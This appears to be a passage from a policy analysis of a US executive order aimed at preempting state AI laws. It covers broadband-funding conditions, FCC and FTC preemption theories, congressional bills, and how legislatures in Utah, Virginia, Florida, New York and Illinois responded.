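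That connection is hard to believe, because a California rule about publishing safety documents doesn't stop anyone from laying cable in a rural county. House Energy and Commerce Democrats (2026) argued in March that Congress had "clearly identified eligible uses" for the money left after deployment. Bullock found nothing in the statute that appears to let Commerce withhold funds to pursue goals that have little to do with broadband. He added that a state could also object that withholding money already awarded is arbitrary, and that it is coercive enough to violate the Spending Clause, the part of the Constitution that authorizes federal grants to states.

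In early November 2025, a federal court in Rhode Island accepted objections of all three kinds in a case about transport grants. The Department of Transportation had required states to help enforce immigration law in return for the money. The court held that the department had exceeded its powers under the grant statutes, acted arbitrarily and violated the Spending Clause. The ruling helps states, but it came from a trial court and concerned different statutes. Bullock would not predict the outcome of a BEAD case, since the differences could help either side. If a court found that the BEAD statute forbids the condition, section 5(a) would have no effect, because it applies only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

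The administration could still get results without winning in court. A state that sued might wait years for its money, which is why Bullock thought the funding section had the most potential to affect state legislation. Poorer rural states have more to fear from that section than California or New York.

So far the main effect has been delay. Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026) reported that on 6 March 2026 NTIA postponed a notice due on 11 March, which was to cover how states could spend the $21 billion and which states might be ineligible. Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026) reported that on 30 June the agency's head, Arielle Roth, promised Congress guidance "this summer". In early September NTIA invited applications to serve locations that earlier rounds had missed, but Neenan's *More Non-Deployment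 Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026) reported that states would have to wait longer for the rest of the guidance. No state is known to have lost BEAD money over an AI law. The delay has also affected states that have passed no AI law the White House dislikes.

It is less clear what happened to Commerce's evaluation of state laws, due on the same day. NTIA needs the evaluation to decide which states lose money. Broadband Breakfast's review of the year's preemption efforts, published on 29 November, covers the order, the White House's recommendations to Congress and the FTC's proposal, but does not mention a Commerce list of state laws.

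In another BEAD dispute, California had until 1 November to accept $1.42 billion for building networks, and accepting would prevent it from enforcing state internet regulations for 14 years, according to *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* (Dayen, 2026). That condition would probably be easier to defend than one about AI laws, because internet rules are obviously connected to a broadband grant.

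### The FCC and the FTC

The Communications Act gives the FCC some power to preempt state laws on "telecommunications services" and "information services". If AI models were either of these, the FCC might be able to adopt a disclosure standard that displaced SB 53. Bullock argues that precedents clearly put AI systems in neither category. Lawrence Spiwak, a committed supporter of preemption, studied the same precedents and called the idea "a Quixotic exercise in futility". Harold Feld of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, essentially agreed. Since Spiwak and Feld disagree about preemption but both think this method won't work, it is probably the weakest tool in the order.

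FCC chairman Brendan Carr had said the agency was "taking a look" at its authority. Bullock also suggests a more modest reading of the order, in which the FCC would draft a standard for Congress to enact. That would be lawful, but Congress, rather than the FCC, would then be preempting state law. Broadband Breakfast's review mentions no FCC proceeding, but one would not be overdue if Commerce has not yet published its list.

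The FTC's theory relies on the federal ban on deceptive business practices. If a model's original output is truthful, as the White House assumes, a state law that makes companies alter it also makes them deceive their customers. A company cannot obey both the state law and the federal ban, so the federal ban prevails.

The first problem is that the original output may not be truthful. A hiring tool's ranking of candidates is a prediction, and a model trained on biased past decisions may predict better after it is adjusted. A company that tells customers about the adjustment is also hardly deceiving them. The FTC read the same ban very differently under President Biden, when its guidance treated the sale or use of racially biased algorithms as a possible violation. The agency did not claim then that the ban overrode any state law, and Bullock believed the preemption theory was new.

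The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, objects to the FTC's role altogether, and told the agency on 31 July that it "does not have the authority to preempt state law." Bullock takes the slightly softer position that a policy statement generally cannot preempt anything on its own, but that companies could cite it when they ask a court to block a state law.

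The FTC voted 2-0 on 1 July to seek comments on a proposed statement, almost four months after the order's deadline. Under the proposal, federal law would override a statute like Colorado's "to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Someone would still have to prove the conflict, so the statement settles very little. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) points out that Colorado had already repealed the law the FTC used as its example. Broadband Breakfast was still calling the statement "proposed" on 29 November, so the FTC had apparently not adopted a final version.

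### Preemption by Congress

A statute would remove most of these problems. On 20 March 2026 the White House published its legislative recommendations, which asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". EPIC called them "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". The exclusions in section 8(b) did not bind members of Congress when they wrote their own bills.

The leading House bill in 2026, the FRONTIER Act, was nevertheless compatible with all three named exclusions. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsored the bill, which would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It expressly preserves state procurement rules and state protections for minors. State laws on data centres would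 also survive, because they fall outside the three areas. The bill also preserves state rules for businesses and people that use AI, which would leave much of Colorado's AI regulation in place. SB 53 is more exposed, because it mainly covers risk transparency and incident reporting.

On 19 November, Trahan outlined a revised bill with a major change, "floor preemption", under which federal rules would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. This is close to the opposite of the framework the order called for, which "must forbid" state laws that conflict with a minimally burdensome policy. The bill had not become law by December 2026, and Democrats take control of the House in January. Under Trahan's version, SB 53 would remain in force wherever it is stricter than the federal rules, although someone would have to decide which of two differently written laws protects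 people more.

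## How defenders of state AI laws read the signed order

Defenders of state AI laws disagreed about how dangerous the signed order was. Many dismissed it as having no legal force, while others expected it to scare legislators whatever the courts decided. They also disagreed about the changes from the leaked draft, which some saw as a real concession and others as a better presentation of the same plan. The 2026 legislative sessions offer some evidence on both questions, though less than either side has claimed.

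### A weak order that might still work

In MacKenzie's *President Signs Preemption Executive Order*, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, predicted that the order would "hit a brick wall in the courts". He said venture capitalists had "cooked up" the order's interstate commerce argument. Wiener, the sponsor of SB 53, promised in Axios' *States defiant in face of Trump's AI executive order* to see the administration in court if it tried to enforce the order. The following Monday, DeSantis said he doubted that the Justice Department would sue over Florida's plans and thought the state would win if it did, according to Fox Business' *DeSantis says Florida can regulate AI despite Trump’s executive order*. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union told Government Technology that the order was unconstitutional because it changed the conditions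 on federal grants retroactively.

The defenders were probably right about most of the law, but a court can only rule on a dispute that reaches it. Gibson Dunn warned that a state suing over the order itself might fail at first, because most of the order only tells agencies to act later. And if a legislature drops a bill out of fear of the order, there is no state law to defend in court.

The American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against corporate concentration, saw the order as a threat rather than a legal instrument. In *Trump Administration Attempts to Bully States on Behalf of Big Tech* (2025), it accepted that the order could not wipe out existing state laws, but called it an attempt to "intimidate and blackmail states through litigation and funding threats". In *CFA Statement on Trump's Executive Order on State AI Regulation* (2025), the Consumer Federation of America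 called the order unworkable and also said it was meant to intimidate.

Bullock argued that small conservative states with large rural populations had the most to fear. He quoted Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, who had said during the summer's moratorium fight that these states need BEAD money, while California and New York "can afford to take a pass". Democrats in California also have political reasons to fight Trump, while Republicans in rural states have reasons to avoid a fight. In Louisiana, one such rural state, officials warned that restrictive AI laws could cost the state roughly $800 million in broadband funding, The Center Square reported.

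Gibson Dunn disagreed, arguing that about $20 billion spread across all the states was too little to change many states' decisions, "especially California". But Bullock did not expect California to give in either, so they disagree mainly about poorer states.

### Concession or packaging

The law firm Gibson Dunn attributed the exclusions in section 8(b) to "intense pressure from Republican-controlled states such as Florida". Few of the people who applied that pressure claimed credit for the exclusions. A column in the Deseret News (2026), a Utah newspaper, made the clearest claim, describing the child safety language as a compromise with Trump voters who had opposed the policy. Davis had already taken some credit for his "four Cs" before the signing. DeSantis said only that the order encouraged much of what Florida was planning.

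The White House added the exception for child safety after three weeks of complaints from its own party, and those complaints are the most likely reason for the change. The best argument against this concession theory is that earlier Republican preemption efforts had usually exempted child safety, so the White House may have just been correcting an omission in the leaked draft.

Those who thought the revision only improved the order's presentation could point to the Task Force and the funding conditions, which remained in the signed version. The two consumer groups did not mention the exclusions in their statements. Bannon told Axios that Sacks was "completely" misleading the president on preemption. Bullock thought the exclusions mattered mainly as a signal of what the White House would leave alone.

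But legislators act on political signals. Kirk Cullimore, the Republican majority leader of the Utah Senate, told Cabrera (2025), in *What Utah leaders say about Trump’s preemption on AI state regulations*, that the exclusions "seriously" decreased his concerns. He believed Trump was looking at California, Colorado and New York, and that Utah could keep regulating how AI deals with consumers, but within two months he turned out to be wrong about Utah.

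### What the defenders wanted instead

Conservative and progressive defenders wanted different things from Washington. Hodges had praised alternative drafts that kept a national AI policy but gave it different aims or fewer targets. Blackburn, who had helped defeat the moratorium, now said she would work with Trump on the federal framework, so she seems to have objected to removing state laws with nothing in their place. Cox still distinguished, as he had in December, between how companies build AI and what they sell to children. In February 2026 he added that the Supreme Court would back him if he acted against sexualised chatbots, according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026).

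Progressives mostly wanted to regulate AI development as well. Alex Bores, the Democratic New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, said Trump was "throwing the door wide open" to out-of-control AI development and called on Congress to set guardrails. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, planned a bill to repeal the order. If the White House spared chatbot laws, it could give Cox much of what he wanted but would offer Bores almost nothing.

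Opposition to the order crossed party lines. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House, called it an "overreaching act" and then sponsored a bill much like California's SB 53.

### Utah, Virginia and Florida

Fiefia's bill, HB 286, would have made frontier AI companies publish safety and child-protection plans, report safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. On 12 February 2026 the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent Cullimore a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), saying it was "categorically opposed" to an "unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that White House officials had already spent two weeks urging Fiefia not to move the bill forward, and had not suggested any changes that would satisfy them.

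KUER reported that the bill won a favourable recommendation in late January and had been stalled since the beginning of February. The memo therefore cannot have started the delay, but the phone calls began at about the time the bill stalled. Within days of the memo, the House majority leader moved to set the bill aside, and it never received a final vote, according to UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026). Melissa McKay, a child safety advocate in Utah, said in Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) that the memo "created enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom it". Fiefia first described the memo as the start of a "partnership and dialogue", but by late March he too blamed the intervention, in NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026).

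This is the best-documented case of the White House stopping a particular bill. It is weaker evidence of the order's effect, because the memo contained no legal argument and no threat to sue or withhold money. Utah's Republican leaders were probably worried about defying a Republican president, and they could have had that worry without any executive order.

The Deseret News column accused the White House of going back on its compromise. On a strict reading, the child safety exclusion did not stop the White House from opposing HB 286, but Republican legislators had taken it as a broader promise. Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) reported that on 3 March more than 50 of them, from 22 states, cited the exclusions in asking Trump to ease the pressure.

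Virginia's legislators, by contrast, talked openly about the order and the money. The Democrats who control the legislature tabled or killed more than a dozen AI bills, partly over broadband funding, according to Pluribus News' *AI legislation falters as White House applies pressure*. Cliff Hayes, the Democrat who chairs the House technology committee, would advance an AI bill only if it did not conflict with Virginia's consumer data law, cost the state much money or clash with Trump's order. Sponsors of the rejected bills mainly cited the order and the broadband money, according to VPM News' *Most artificial intelligence legislation in Virginia was tabled until 2027* (2026).

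Hayes even withdrew his own bill on bots that buy up concert tickets after officials reviewing the session's AI bills flagged it as a risk to the funding. He confirmed this in WMRA's *Trump order looms as Virginia legislators consider regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). The Commerce Department had not published a list of onerous laws, so Hayes, a cautious chairman, had to guess what it would include and interpreted the term broadly. It is very unlikely that the department had ticket bots in mind.

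The sum at stake was also a guess. Hayes put it at $300 million and then at more than $800 million in February. By May, his estimate was $1.48 billion, according to WMRA's *Trump EO impacts new artificial intelligence laws in Virginia* (2026). That is roughly Virginia's whole BEAD allocation, but section 5(a) puts only the non-deployment part at risk.

Michelle Maldonado, a Democratic delegate, had expected the child safety exclusion to protect her bill on children and chatbots. She then cited the White House's warning to Utah as a reason for the House's caution. Her colleagues postponed the bill to 2027.

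Virginia retreated partly for fear of losing money, but Hayes also thought many of the bills were premature and technically unsound. Saddam Salim, a Democratic state senator whose bill on health insurers' use of AI was among those postponed, told VPM News in February that the funding concerns were "real". By May he was saying, in Cardinal News' *AI bills faced a logjam in the General Assembly* (2026), that legislators were using the order as a "smoke screen" for moving too slowly. Some of the bills might have failed anyway, but Hayes had made the order one of his tests and, by his own account, gave up a bill because of it. That makes Virginia the strongest evidence for the deterrence argument, though it doesn't fit Bullock's version well, because he expected Republican states to be the ones that gave way.

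Florida's case is less clear than either. DeSantis's AI Bill of Rights would have barred companion chatbots, which imitate emotional relationships, from talking to minors without parental consent. The state Senate passed it on 4 March with two votes against. Daniel Perez, the Republican speaker of the Florida House, refused to take it up and said the House and the White House were "on the same page" (Caputo, 2026, *DeSantis’ AI Bill of Rights clears Senate*). The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, had reported that the administration contacted Perez about the bill.

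DeSantis tried again in a special session in April, and Perez refused again, this time citing Trump's order. But the two men had been feuding for more than a year. WLRN's *Florida Speaker kills DeSantis’ AI regulation, vaccine repeal bills* (2026) reported that Perez shelved the governor's vaccine bill in the same announcement, though the order has nothing to do with vaccines. Perez may well have believed what he said about federal leadership, but the feud alone could explain his refusal.

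Perez left open the possibility of state regulation, telling reporters that if Congress failed to act, "the state's got to do what we have to do", as the Miami Herald's *GOP-led Florida House plays hardball with DeSantis on AI, medical freedom* reported. His successor, Sam Garrison, urged the House in November to treat the dangers of AI as urgent, according to Rohrer and Goñi-Lessan (2026), in *Affordability, AI on agenda as legislature starts new term*. Hayes has also promised new AI bills in Virginia for 2027. In both states, the order may have delayed regulation of the industry by only a year or so.

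### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, eight days after Trump signed the order. She did so on condition that legislators amend it to be closer to California's SB 53. DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025) suggested that the order might already have influenced her, because on the day Trump signed it she had sent legislators a rewrite of the act almost identical to SB 53.

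The timing is weak evidence that the signed order prompted Hochul's rewrite of the bill. Her staff must have prepared the rewrite before the signing, and technology companies had been lobbying against the bill. She could have been reacting to the leaked draft, but the draft attacked SB 53 by name, so copying SB 53 would have been unlikely to placate the White House.

The final law is weaker than the bill that New York legislators passed in June 2025. That bill would have banned releasing models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and fined repeat offenders up to $30 million. The law drops the ban and lowers the maximum fine to $3 million. But developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and New York is setting up an office to enforce the law. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) reported in its April update that the legislature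 has since enacted the amendments as agreed.

Illinois went further than either state. Its legislature passed SB 315 in the spring with nearly unanimous support, and the governor signed it in July 2026. Large frontier developers will need annual independent audits from 2028, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) described as a first for any state. The sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed Trump's threat when Levy asked about it: "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent." Bullock would have predicted this defiance, since Illinois is a Democratic state.

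### What the counts can show

Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 109 state AI laws enacted by 1 July 2026, down from 121 by the same date in 2025. The number of states enacting them fell more sharply, from 39 to 29, although ten of the remaining states were still in session.

If fear of losing grants explained the fall, states with more BEAD money should have been less likely to pass AI laws. States without a new AI law did have more BEAD funding on average, $920.9 million against $742.2 million for states with one, but the difference depends on California. Brennen calculated that moving California alone into the group with new laws would change the averages to $779.6 million for states without one and $873.7 million for states with one. Party made little difference either. 61% of states under full Republican control had passed an AI law, against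 69% of those under full Democratic control.

The Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that tracks state legislation, told Levy in June that legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. Levy took this as a sign that the order had not discouraged states. The number of introductions, which includes all of Virginia's bills, is poor evidence of that because a legislator can introduce a bill at little risk and the pressure comes later.

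Failed bills are also poor evidence of the order's effect, because most AI bills fail in an ordinary year. In 2025, before the order existed, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* tracked 210 bills that could affect private companies' AI, and only 20 passed both chambers. Blaming the order for a particular bill's failure requires more specific evidence, such as Hayes's account of his own bill.

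The order may have had more influence on what states regulated. Fourteen states, eight of them under full Republican control, passed laws on companion chatbots or similar systems in the first half of 2026, whereas only California and New York had done so in 2025. Brennen suggests that child safety seemed safe to regulate because the order excludes it. He concedes that the subject would have attracted attention anyway, and the deaths of teenagers who had confided in chatbots inspired several of the bills. The number of new laws on data centres, which the order also excludes, rose only from 27 to 28.

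### The cost of 50 rulebooks

Supporters of the order can cite the same figures as proof of the patchwork they complain about. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) argued on the day of the signing that differing state rules could leave small firms and startups without the tools they need to compete. The Chamber also asked Congress for a permanent federal framework, so it did not consider the order enough.

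The complaint is weak against the laws that Bores and Wiener sponsored. New York and California apply their main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and Hochul's amendments made New York's law more like California's. A small company might still pay more for a model because of these laws, but it would not have to write a safety framework in either state.

Differences among state laws are a bigger problem with chatbots. Most of the new laws build on California's and New York's 2025 laws, but Republican-sponsored bills are more likely to require strict age checks and parental oversight. A company offering a companion chatbot nationwide has to keep track of all these laws, and under section 8(b) of the order, the White House cannot ask Congress to preempt the ones that protect children.
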